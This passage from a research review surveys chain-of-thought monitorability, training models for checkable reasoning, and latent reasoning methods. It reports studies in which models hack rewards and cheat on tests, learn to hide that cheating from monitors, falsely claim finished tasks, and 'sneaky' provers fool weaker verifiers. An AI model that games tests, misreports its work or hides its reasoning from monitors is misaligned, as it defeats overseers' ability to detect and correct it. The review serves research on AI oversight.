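Like METR, OpenAI's researchers care more about what a monitor can detect than about whether the text is complete. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The text is not fully faithful because it omits a step, but a monitor that knows 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it. The researchers therefore measure monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict a stated property of the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated.

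Their score comes from Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, and they call it g-mean²:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cheating runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of honest runs that it doesn't flag. The monitor's score is the product of the two. Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and is honest in 900. A monitor that flags 80 of the cheating runs and wrongly flags 90 of the honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags runs at random half the time scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One that never flags anything classifies 90% of these runs correctly but scores 0, because its true positive rate is 0.

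The score doesn't depend on how common cheating is, so researchers can compare models that cheat at different rates. For the same reason, it doesn't show how many alarms are false. In the example, 90 of the 170 alarms are false. If the model cheated in only 10 of the 1,000 runs, the same monitor would raise 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones, and still score 0.72. Guan and colleagues did not adjust their monitors to keep false alarms low on ordinary traffic and left that for later work.

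To compute the score, researchers need evidence of what the model did that doesn't come from its chain of thought. One method is to set a programming task with tests that no honest solution could pass. If the model's program passes, the model must have cheated. Another method is to use problems that can be solved in only a few ways. For a physics problem about the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, experts listed three ways to find the answer, each relying on particular theorems. If the model gets the right answer, the monitor should find one of those ways in the chain of thought.

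The third method uses hints, and the researchers cannot tell which individual answers the hint caused. Suppose a model picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or about 71% of the hinted answers, and Guan and colleagues give a monitor the full score for true positives if it flags that many. But the model might have followed the hint 80% of the time and guessed the rest of the time, which would produce the same figures. The hint would then have caused 94% of the hinted answers, and a monitor could miss a quarter of the answers it caused and still get the full score.

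Chance can also distort the monitorability score. In one test that gave a model a motive to fail on purpose, monitorability appeared to drop late in training. In their 2026 release, Guan and colleagues trace the drop to ordinary wrong answers that had looked deliberate. They now use one part of the data to choose which questions to count and another to score them.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (Guan et al., December 2025) reports results from 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. Models that wrote longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answers. This held even when the monitor saw only the chain of thought, though monitors that saw everything usually did best.

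The exceptions fit the distinction between needed and unneeded reasoning. In one set of tasks, the model's tools were broken or key information was missing, and some models claimed to have finished anyway. Monitors missed some of these lies, and Guan and colleagues point out that a lie this simple probably requires no written reasoning. Monitorability was also very low in a test of whether models side with the user when judging personal disputes.

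These results suggest that a developer could run a smaller model that writes more reasoning instead of a large one that writes little. OpenAI found that this can make monitoring much easier with a small loss of capability, though it takes more computing power. A developer can also question the model afterwards, for instance by asking whether it did anything "sketchy". The chain of thought that the model wrote while preparing its reply was more useful to monitors than the reply itself.

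All the monitors in the study were OpenAI models, which may have found text from other OpenAI models easier to interpret. The scores are also for models from 2025, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, reports lower scores.

### Text that is written but hard to read

A monitor can fail because the model left something out or because the monitor cannot understand what the model wrote. The cause may depend on the monitor. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues imagine a faithful chain of thought in French that contains everything the monitor needs but is useless to it because it cannot read French. Text that switches between languages is not a problem for a monitor that can read all of them.

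Compressed notes work similarly. For the road map, a model might write "AB AC; BD stop; CE EF ok". A reader with the map can follow and check this, but one without it may not even realise that the letters are places. In a harder case from Guan and colleagues' mathematics problems, a model reached the right answer through a confusing passage that seemed to use the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about remainders after division, but never named it. The monitor could not confirm which method the model had used. In another run, the model named the theorem and its reasoning was easy to follow.

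Text like this may become more common, because ordinary language is wordier than it needs to be and a model under pressure to keep its notes short may settle on something more compact. Korbak and colleagues think that what models learn from human text counteracts this by inclining them to use words as people do. They add that nothing guarantees this, and that a model could in principle give words meanings that no reader can recover.

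Some chains of thought already contain strange grammar or words used in odd ways. Guan and colleagues say earlier work described such passages without measuring their effect. They don't count the passages, but reason that if odd wording hides something a monitor needs, the monitor will make more mistakes and g-mean² will fall. This is a sensible way to measure the harm, but it can't show whether the odd wording helps the model.

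The cutting and rewording tests can help show whether a model uses the strange passages in its reasoning. If a researcher deletes the passages and the model answers just as well, it probably did not need them. If the model does worse after the passages are reworded in plain English, the original wording may have carried information, or the rewording may have lost a detail. Lanham and colleagues found that rewording did not hurt performance, but their model wrote ordinary English, so the result may not apply to strange text from newer models.

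In one experiment, Guan and colleagues deliberately rewarded a model for chains of thought that made its later actions hard to predict, and monitorability fell sharply. At first this was mostly because the model wrote much less. Later the length levelled off but monitorability kept falling, and some chains of thought consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel". Guan and colleagues think it unlikely that the word was a code, but they could not fully rule it out.

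## Training models to write reasoning that others can check

Rewarding a model for clear notes may not make it easier to monitor, even if rewarding unpredictable notes makes it harder. Training a model to set out its solution clearly helps users who want a correct answer, but similar training may make cheating harder to detect, because the model may learn to write notes that merely look innocent.

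### A game between a strong model and a weak judge

In a prover-verifier game, a strong model (the prover) writes solutions and a weaker one (the verifier) learns to judge whether they are correct. The developer rewards the prover for being correct and for convincing the verifier. Because a strong prover can convince a weak verifier of something false, the developer also trains the prover to write convincing wrong solutions and trains the verifier on them.

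Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, ran the first large test of the idea at OpenAI, using models from the GPT-4 family and school arithmetic problems. Their main verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by the computing power used to train it. They set aside half the problems for training each model and ran several rounds of these steps:

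1. The verifier reads solutions from earlier provers, half of them right and half wrong, and learns to give the right ones higher scores.
2. The prover gets a problem and, at random, one of two roles. The "helpful" role calls for a correct solution that the verifier will accept, and the "sneaky" role for an incorrect one that it will accept.
3. A program compares the prover's final answer with the known answer, and the prover's reward combines the result with the verifier's score.
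4. The prover's new solutions, including the sneaky ones, go into the verifier's training data for the next round.

The most effective reward compared several solutions to the same problem. Suppose a prover in the helpful role writes four solutions, which the verifier scores at 5, 3, 1 and −1. The average is 2, so the first solution is 3 above average and the second is 1 above. If the first is wrong and the second is right, their rewards are −3 and +1. The other two are below average, so each gets −1 whether or not it is right. The largest penalties therefore go to wrong solutions with high scores, and even a correct solution is penalized if its score is below average. In the sneaky role, the rewards for the first two solutions would be +3 and −1.

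Ideally, the verifier would accept every solution from the helpful prover, all of which would be correct (completeness), and reject every incorrect solution that any similar prover could write (soundness). Kirchner and colleagues proved that an idealised version of the game has a stable outcome exactly when both properties hold, though real models can only approximate them.

### The legibility tax

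For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate. But it began solving each problem in several ways, and later its solutions became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They were slower and less accurate with this prover's solutions than with those it wrote before training, especially on problems it often got wrong.

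The game avoided this. After training, the helpful prover solved many more problems, and the contractors could judge its solutions as well as before. However, it was less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracies at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the one trained only for correctness.

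The sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and its mistakes became subtler. In one late example, it set up the wrong equation from the problem's wording and then solved it neatly. The contractors also found the later mistakes harder to spot, which suggests that mistakes that fool a small model also fool people in a hurry. But that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. There is stronger evidence that people could judge the helpful prover's solutions.

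The verifier's size also mattered. When it was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and produced weak provers. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. The method also needs problems with known answers, and the problems used were easy, with fairly standard solutions. Like a formal proof, a convincing solution does not show how the model found the answer.

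Models trained for correct answers can still write reasoning that a weaker reader can use. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models. They gave weaker models the beginning of each chain and checked whether those models could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to write less helpful text, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate and ranked 11th for helpfulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the three most accurate and ranked first. Scores from open-source reward models, which developers use to grade text during training, did not track how much the text helped weaker models, so a developer who wants this helpfulness may have to reward it specifically.

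Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting the verifier question the prover over several turns. Two follow-ups from 2026 tried this with existing models, without further training. In *Trust but Verify*, the verifier sees the prover's answer, its supporting claims and a paragraph of reasoning, but not its private notes. The paper offers no formal guarantee, because the prover may defend a wrong answer persuasively and the verifier may miss the error.

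*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tested that risk on 198 graduate-level science questions. The prover, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the right answer but was instructed to defend a wrong one to a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted the wrong answer 12 times. When Sonnet was also told that its judge was a smaller model, Haiku accepted the wrong answer 18 times. These rates are low for a weaker judge, but the test covered only two strategies, and a judge that rejected almost everything would score even better on it.

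### When training penalises suspicious notes

Training can also make notes less useful as evidence of what a model is doing. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. They used an older model, GPT-4o, to look for cheating by OpenAI's then most advanced model as it trained on programming tasks. Two cheats had spread to nearly all the tasks. GPT-4o caught 95% of the instances when it could read the model's chain of thought and 60% when it could see only the model's actions and outputs.

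An obvious remedy is to penalise the model whenever its notes reveal cheating. Baker and colleagues tried this on a less advanced model, using programming tasks in which a separate program could detect the main form of cheating. They trained one copy of the model just to pass the tests, and another to pass them without alerting a monitor that read only its notes.

The copy trained against the monitor cheated less than the other copy and wrote more genuine solutions. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of its cheating that the monitor detected fell almost to zero. The monitor caught nearly all of the other copy's cheating. Without the separate program, the researchers could not have told that the copy trained against the monitor was cheating, because it performed well and its notes looked clean.

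Early in training, the penalty produced more genuine solutions and no extra cheating. About a quarter of the way through, cheating that got past the monitor began to rise quickly. A developer could stop before that point, but only with an independent way to measure cheating, which is often missing outside an experiment. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may have to leave the notes alone and accept a somewhat weaker or more expensive model, a tradeoff they call a "monitorability tax".

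The cheats in this experiment were simple enough that the model may not have needed to write about them, and more complex ones may be harder to hide.

This result does not necessarily conflict with the success of prover-verifier games, because the training was different. In the games, a program had the right answers, and the verifier kept learning from attempts to fool it. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, a model got the same reward whether it had stopped cheating or had only stopped writing about it.

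### Private notes and a public explanation

One solution is to have the model write private notes and a separate explanation for users. The developer keeps the notes for monitors without grading them, and trains the explanation to be clear and suitable for users. Kirchner and colleagues suggested training a second model to turn rough working into a readable proof. Baker and colleagues similarly suggested showing users a summary written by another model.

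OpenAI adopted this separation in o1-preview, its first public reasoning model, released in September 2024. Pachocki writes that the company hid the chain of thought to protect it from pressure to supervise it. If users could read it, it would have to follow OpenAI's content policies. He says that preventing distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the text, was a secondary reason. OpenAI's statement at the time included both monitoring and competitive advantage among its reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how much each one counted.

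*Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* criticizes OpenAI for charging developers who build on the model for reasoning tokens they never see. Hiding the reasoning also means that outsiders have to rely on OpenAI to monitor it.

Kim and Lee tested the two-text design on a small scale. They trained one model, the solver, only to answer arithmetic problems correctly. They then froze it and trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite its solutions. The translator played the prover-verifier game, with a large penalty for changing the solver's answer. The results on 1,024 test problems were:

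| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The legibility tax almost disappeared, but the comparison with the ordinary game may exaggerate the benefit because the single prover had no chance to reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee used small, older models. They thought the sample translations looked shorter and better organised, but did not test whether people found them easier to check.

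They also call a translation "faithful" if it gives the same final answer as the solver, and 99.8% of the translations did. But a translation can match the answer without reflecting how the solver reached it, so a monitor still needs the solver's own notes.

### Pressure that reaches ungraded notes

Keeping the private notes separate has become harder. Pachocki says OpenAI has tried to maintain its rule against supervising them, but that models now mix reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. An AI agent repairing a program might reason about the fault, run a test, report to the user and then reason again. OpenAI has to supervise many of the messages and tool calls, so the line between supervised text and private notes is less clear.

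Training on the messages can change the notes because the same parameters produce both. Baker and colleagues list other indirect pressures, such as penalties for long reasoning. Showing users a summary instead of the notes may not remove the pressure completely. If users choose between answers partly by their summaries, and the developer trains on those choices, the model may learn to write notes that produce more appealing summaries.

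Notes can become uninformative even when the developer grades only the final output. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, gave models faulty rewards on three tasks. One task set a word limit in its instructions but rewarded answers that exceeded it. The models learned to exceed the limit while writing notes mainly about how to stay within it. Across the three tasks, a monitor reading the notes flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited the faulty reward.

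To fix this, Yan and Hewitt had a language model infer from outputs and their rewards what the reward actually favoured, then added its description to the prompts during training. Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the metric. One model's notes on a programming task included "We need to produce buggy solution". The flaws in these rewards were simple and consistent, and subtler ones would probably be harder to describe.

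### Can one text serve both purposes?

An untouched record of a model's reasoning is useful as evidence because training never rewarded the model for making it look good. A polished explanation is clear because of that kind of reward, so strictly speaking no single text can be both. But a developer might train the model to write more informative reasoning without rewarding it for reasoning that appears innocent.

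In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to state how added information, such as a suggested answer, affected their reasoning. In one of their three methods, AI judges graded the written reasoning. This method still puts direct pressure on the reasoning, but it rewards disclosure, whereas the penalty that Baker and colleagues tested discouraged it.

Monitorability generally improved under all three methods, but Fu and colleagues show that the usual score can overstate the gain. They calculate that the monitor with a perfect detection score in the earlier hint example may have caught between 58% and 100% of the answers that the hint actually caused. On one test, training raised a small Qwen model's score by 12.45 points under the optimistic assumption and lowered it by 6.22 points under the pessimistic one.

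Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, use no monitor at all during training. They reward notes for making the model's own output more predictable. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt's reward is based on this quantity:

log (probability of the output after its own notes ÷ average probability of that output after the notes from every attempt)

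Suppose that, across four attempts, one output has a probability of 0.8 after its own notes and 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04 after the others. The average is 0.25, so the quantity is log(0.8/0.25), or about 1.16. If the output were equally likely after all four sets of notes, the quantity would be 0, because reading the notes would not help anyone predict it. In principle, notes that openly state a plan to cheat can score as high as notes that openly state a plan to do honest work. The training also focuses on the least informative notes and discourages the model from changing which outputs follow from given notes, which makes it harder for the model to develop a private code.

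In one test, Anwar and colleagues started with a GPT-OSS-120B model they had trained to write shorter notes. An AI judge rated the notes from 0 to 4 for completeness and readability, and the shortening had lowered the average on graduate-level science questions from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56.3% of that loss and kept 80.2% of the reduction in tokens. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 23.6% of the loss and kept 72.5% of the reduction. The model's accuracy on the mathematics and on general exam questions stayed the same or improved. However, rewarding longer notes was competitive with the new training in this test.

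The method had a clearer advantage with a small Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks without alerting a monitor. After the new training, the share of outputs that cheated fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cheating, up from 1.4%. False alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding the model for notes of about the same length raised detection only to 3.9%, so extra length does not explain the improvement. Anwar and colleagues say it is not yet known how well the gains would survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

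## Reasoning in hidden states instead of words

A model that reasons in words has to write each step one token at a time from its vocabulary, however it was trained. In latent reasoning, the model works through several steps in its hidden states instead. Supporters hope this will shorten reasoning and reduce the computation it takes, and perhaps improve it, because a vector can hold more information than a word.

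### How much a token or a vector can hold

One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A choice among 100,000 equally likely tokens carries log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. Tokens in real text carry less on average because many are easy to predict. A hidden state made of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits of memory, nearly 4,000 times the 16.6 bits.

A model can use only a small part of that memory. Later layers respond almost identically to two vectors that differ slightly in a few numbers, so those differences convey no information. The model also has to learn how to store each fact in the vector and retrieve it. On the earlier map with six places, a vector that records which places are reachable conveys at most six bits, one for each place. That is about twice as much as a token that names one of the places, which conveys about 2.6 bits.

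A transformer needs tokens only to carry information from its top layer back to the bottom. Passing hidden states back directly should therefore help most when a problem needs more consecutive steps than the model has layers.

### Feeding the last hidden state back in

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, the method that uses the last hidden state as the next input. The difficulty is in training it, because nobody knows the right vectors for the model to imitate. Hao and colleagues began with written solutions and removed them in stages. For the road map, the stages would be:

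1. The model learns to write "A to C. C to E. E to F. Answer: F."
2. It produces one vector, then writes "C to E. E to F. Answer: F."
3. It produces two vectors, then writes "E to F. Answer: F."
4. It produces three vectors, then writes only the answer.

Training scores only the text after the vectors, so the vectors don't have to encode the missing sentence. They can encode anything that helps the model write that text.

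Hao and colleagues tested Coconut with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes a network of invented categories in statements such as "Every yumpus is a rempus", and solving it amounts to finding a path through the network. The token counts below include the answer and one token for each Coconut vector, but not pause tokens.

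| Method | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | ProsQA accuracy | ProsQA tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 25.0 | 77.5% | 49.4 |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 2.2 | 76.7% | 8.2 |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 8.2 | 97.0% | 14.2 |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 8.2 | 76.1% | 14.2 |
| Pause tokens with the stages | 24.1% | 2.2 | 96.6% | 8.2 |

On ProsQA, Coconut did much better than written steps while using less than a third of the tokens. The model that wrote its steps sometimes reached a dead end and invented a link to escape. But a model with pause tokens, shown in the last row of the table, did almost as well as Coconut after the same staged training. A pause token is a fixed marker that carries no result from the top layer to the bottom, so this casts doubt on the usual explanation for Coconut's success. Most of the gain on ProsQA probably came from the training. Hao and colleagues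 remark that computing capacity may not be the bottleneck on such puzzles.

On GSM8K the vectors did matter, since Coconut scored ten points more than pause tokens. Written steps still beat it by almost nine points.

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, blame the gap on the staged training, because a model that learns one stage badly carries the fault into the next. CODI trains a single model on two tasks at once. In the teacher task, the model learns to write out the steps and then the answer. In the student task, it produces six vectors and then the answer. Both tasks lead up to the words "The answer is:", and training pushes the student's hidden states at the colon towards the teacher's, in every layer. The quantity that training reduces is

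L = α × L(teacher) + β × L(student) + γ × L(match)

The first two terms measure errors in the text. The third is the average difference between the two sets of hidden states, and α, β and γ set how much each term counts.

With GPT-2, CODI scored 43.7% on GSM8K, against 44.1% for written steps, and took about a third of the time. Without the matching term, it scored 24.5%. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, CODI scored 55.6%, against 61.6% for written steps. CODI fell further behind on the larger model, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

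CODI also shows that a vector's size is a poor guide to its usefulness. With GPT-2, six vectors replace about 25 tokens and give roughly the same accuracy. The vectors take up about 73,700 bits, nearly 190 times as many as the tokens can carry, which is at most about 390. Using more than six vectors lowered accuracy, and Shen and colleagues suggest that most of the problems need no further steps and that longer chains are harder to train.

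### Following several roads at once

Vectors have a clearer advantage in principle when a problem requires a search. On the road map, a vector can follow every open road at once, while a writer has to follow one at a time and may choose badly:

| Step | Places the vector newly reaches | One possible written search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B and C | A to B |
| 2 | D and E | B to D, a dead end |
| 3 | F | Back to A, then A to C |
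| 4 | | C to E |
| 5 | | E to F |

A written search that happens to try C first also finishes in three steps, but luck matters more on a bigger map. If three roads leave every place and no two roads lead to the same place, 81 places lie four roads from the start. A written search may have to visit 120 places to find the right one, while the vector search takes four steps.

Zhu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can search like this. In their construction, the vector after *c* steps is

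t(c) = (1 / √|V(c)|) × (sum of u(v) for every place v in V(c))

Here V(c) is the set of places within *c* roads of the start, |V(c)| is the number of places in it, and u(v) is the vector for place *v*. The first layer copies the start and end of each road onto the marker that closes the road's entry in the question. The second layer compares the current vector with each road's start and adds the road's end if its start is already in the set. A filter then removes faint traces of other places and gives the remaining places equal weight.

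Their theorem says that one fixed setting of the model's parameters gives the right answer for every network up to a chosen size, as long as the model takes enough steps. It needs more steps than the network's diameter, which is the length of the longest of the shortest routes between two places. The theorem also assumes that:

- the question names two destinations, exactly one of which is reachable
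- the input, including the vectors, stays within a fixed maximum length
- every place has its own token, and the tokens' vectors are all at right angles to one another
- the length of the vectors can grow in proportion to the vocabulary.

The last two assumptions are hard to meet. A vector of 4,096 numbers allows at most 4,096 directions that are all at right angles to one another, far fewer than the 100,000 tokens of a typical vocabulary. If the directions are only nearly at right angles, the places in a large set become harder to tell apart.

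The theorem does not prove that written reasoning must be slower. The best known written method is the search that Merrill and Sabharwal described, but Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a shorter one exists. A proof that no shorter method exists would establish a difference in speed between the two forms.

The theorem guarantees that suitable parameters exist, but training might still fail to find them. In the experiments, training found something close. The small trained model's vectors gave more weight to reachable places than to others, and the most weight to those it had just reached, even though each training example showed only one correct route. The two-layer Coconut model also solved more of the puzzles than a 12-layer model that wrote out its steps, which solved only 83%. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation for why the weight stays spread across several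 places, based on a simplified two-layer model. During training, how strongly that model favours roads out of the places it has found stays within limits, so it never favours one option enough to drop the alternatives.

Hao and colleagues saw signs of the same behaviour in GPT-2. When they made the model switch to words after one vector, it gave its highest probability, 0.33, to a category called "lempus". After two vectors, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows directly from "grimpus", another of the first options, but not from "lempus". The model had evidently kept "grimpus" as a possibility. However, pause tokens worked almost as well on these puzzles, so keeping several routes in one vector is not the only way to solve them.

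### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer reopens the route from top to bottom within a single token. Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model released in July 2026 by the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin. It works like this:

1. The model turns the text into vectors and passes them through its 22 layers, as usual.
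2. It puts the resulting hidden states back into layer 1 and runs them through the same 22 layers again.
3. After the second run, it picks a token.

This gives the token 44 layers' worth of computation, though the model stores the parameters of only 22. The larger version of Ouro, a looped model from ByteDance and several universities, runs 48 layers four times, for 192 layers' worth. The idea of looping layers dates from 2018, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses it. A looped model still produces tokens, so it can also write a chain of thought.

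Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, report that the larger Ouro base model, with 2.6 billion parameters, scored 90.9% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Qwen3-8B, a base model with three times as many parameters, scored 62.3%. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, a version of Ouro trained to write out its reasoning scored 3% with one run through its layers, 52% with two, 70% with three and 65% with four.

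In separate experiments, small models stored about two bits of factual information per parameter with or without looping, but looping helped them combine what they knew. In one test, models had to solve long nested calculations, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23, without writing any steps. On the longest calculations, a model with 12 different layers got 34.8% right, while one that ran three layers four times, using the same amount of computation, got 92.2%.

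Most comparisons are less fair than that one. Ouro matches models with more parameters, but running through its layers four times takes about four times as much computing as running through them once. *SMELT* (2026), from Tsinghua University, ByteDance and others, therefore compares models with nearly equal computing per token, parameters and memory for earlier tokens. It uses mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, but uses only a few of them for any one token. Extra experts add parameters but very little computing. In one pair, the ordinary model has 12 layers, vectors of 1,280 numbers and 192 experts in each layer. The looped model runs its middle six layers twice, shortens the vectors to 1,056 numbers to offset the extra computing, and has 288 experts in each layer to make up for the lost parameters.

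Across models of up to 54 billion parameters, the looped design predicted text equally well with 6.8–18.0% less training computation. That saving is useful but much smaller than the advantage Ouro's scores suggest. Two runs through the middle layers worked better than three or four, because the designers had to shorten the vectors further for each extra run.

An earlier comparison by Schwethelm and colleagues, which *SMELT* discusses, favored models without looping. The looped models used the same amount of computing but had fewer parameters, and running a layer *r* times was worth about r^0.46 different layers, so two runs were worth about 1.4 layers and four runs about 1.9. The two results are compatible if looping is a good use of computing but a poor substitute for parameters.

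Nanbeige4.2-3B does well for its size, scoring 92.7% on GSM8K before any training as an assistant. An earlier Nanbeige model, which also has three billion parameters outside its vocabulary tables, scored 85.9%. The developers also changed the training data, so looping may account for only part of the improvement. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) reports that more than two runs brought little further gain, slowed training a lot and made it less stable.

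### Learned tokens that are not words

A model can also stop using words and still use tokens. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, add 64 new tokens to a model's vocabulary, with labels such as "C", "AE" and "F". The new tokens mean nothing at first. The method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought, gives them a use in three steps:

1. The model reads a question, a written solution and a string of new tokens, and learns to produce the answer. The new tokens can draw on the written solution, but the answer cannot, so anything useful in the solution has to reach the answer through the positions of the new tokens.
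2. The written solution disappears. The model produces new tokens from the question alone and learns to answer after them. It goes through steps 1 and 2 three times.
3. The model tries several strings of new tokens for each question, another model grades the answers, and training reinforces the strings that led to good ones.

Ramji and colleagues compared this with training the same model, Qwen3-8B, to reason in words. The counts include both the reasoning and the answer.

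| Test | Accuracy in words | Tokens in words | Accuracy with new tokens | Tokens with new tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.6% | 1,671 | 90.8% | 144 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 51.5% | 1,382 | 50.5% | 174 |
| AIME 2025 | 25.6% | 9,343 | 24.4% | 3,438 |

On MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, accuracy is only one or two points lower with about a tenth of the tokens, which is impressive. The AIME result is harder to interpret. The model used 3,438 tokens on average, of which at most 128 could be new tokens. The other 3,300 or more must have been in the answer, where the model could write in words, so it apparently still did much of its working there.

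The written baseline on AIME was also weak. Ramji and colleagues had switched off Qwen3-8B's built-in thinking mode. Using a different set-up, Zhu, Wang and colleagues found that the model scored 66.7% on the same competition. So Abstract Chain-of-Thought matches moderately good written reasoning, but nobody has shown that it matches the long chains of thought that today's reasoning models write for hard problems.

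Since there are only 64 new tokens, each carries at most six bits, less than half of what a word token could. The savings in tokens therefore cannot come from each token carrying more information. Many of the written tokens may have been unnecessary, and the hidden states at the new tokens' positions can also carry results forward. The choice and order of the new tokens still matter. When Ramji and colleagues shuffled them, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, about the level of the model before the new training.

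Another design, the full-bandwidth transformer of August 2026, which Raschka summarises, combines the chosen token with the last hidden state to form the next input. A one-billion-parameter model built this way wrote shorter reasoning on MATH-500 without losing accuracy, but its reasoning was no longer shorter after it was trained to follow instructions.

### What it costs to train and run

Written reasoning is convenient to train on because the text already exists. A model can process every position of a 1,000-token solution in a single forward pass, which suits chips that do many calculations at once. Coconut loses this advantage. Its second vector depends on the first, which the model has to compute before it can go on. Training with *n* vectors takes *n* + 1 forward passes one after another, so six vectors take seven passes. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens. Even if one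 vector replaced ten of them, each training example could need hundreds of passes in sequence. (Reinforcement learning on written reasoning also generates its text one token at a time, but it can then compute the correction for the whole text at once.)

Abstract Chain-of-Thought avoids the problem because its tokens, once chosen, are fixed, as words are. Looped models also avoid it, since each run through the layers handles all positions together, but the extra runs take more computation. In *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026), a small model processed 131,500 tokens a second in training when it ran its layers once. A version that ran them twice processed 87,600 tokens a second and predicted text slightly better.

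Long chains of calculation can also make training unstable. To correct an early vector, training has to trace its effect through every later one, and small disturbances can grow along the way. Zhu, Wang and colleagues started training Ouro with eight runs through the layers but cut them to four after sudden jumps in the model's errors. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026), which tried up to 32 runs in its smallest models, reports that some settings never trained stably.

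Adding runs after training doesn't always improve a model's answers, either. Ouro's AIME score fell from 65% at four runs to 39% at eight. Raschka describes a 2025 model that performed better with extra runs because its developers had varied the number of runs during training. It kept improving on arithmetic and programming well beyond eight runs, though its score on a common-sense test levelled off at about eight.

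Looping also uses more memory. A transformer stores results for every earlier token at every layer to avoid recomputing them, so a model that runs its layers four times stores four sets. Ouro can generate text using only the last set, which leaves its GSM8K score almost unchanged (78.9%) and lowers its MATH-500 score from 82.4% to 80.4%. It still needs all four sets while processing the question. In Nanbeige's tests, sharing one set between both runs lowered performance, so the released model stores two.

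Latent methods still depend on written reasoning for training. Coconut, CODI and Abstract Chain-of-Thought all learn from worked solutions in text or formulas. When Hao and colleagues left out the training stages that start from these solutions, Coconut did no better than a model that answered immediately. This makes such methods hard to use on problems that nobody has worked out in writing.

Coconut and CODI have a further disadvantage for reinforcement learning, which works by trying different solutions and reinforcing the better ones. A model that writes its reasoning picks each token partly by chance, so it can try several solutions to a problem and choose the most common answer. CODI, by contrast, produces the same vectors every time it is given the same question. Shen and colleagues suggest adding controlled randomness but did not test it. Most of the evidence for the two methods comes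 from small models. The largest model in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, a 2026 study that reproduced both, was Qwen3-4B, which has four billion parameters.

Looped models do sample tokens at random, but Zhu, Wang and colleagues got no significant gain from reinforcement learning on Ouro. Ouro can stop after fewer than four runs when a token seems easy, whereas standard software for fast text generation is designed for models in which every token takes the same path. Fixing the number of runs at four solved that problem but did not raise the scores. The researchers suspect that the models could not improve further because they were too small and had already learned too much from worked examples.

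## Reading hidden reasoning and translating it into words

When a model reasons in vectors, a monitor has no text to read, but the developer can record the vectors and try to work out what they contain. If this were reliable, a model could reason in whatever form worked best while people oversaw it in words. So far, researchers can recover the intermediate results of simple arithmetic from small models that reason this way, and they can turn the hidden states of large models into readable and often informative descriptions. But they cannot yet tell from a description alone which of its claims are true.

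The same tools apply to models that write out their reasoning, because those models also do a lot of computation in hidden states before producing each token.

### From single words to full descriptions

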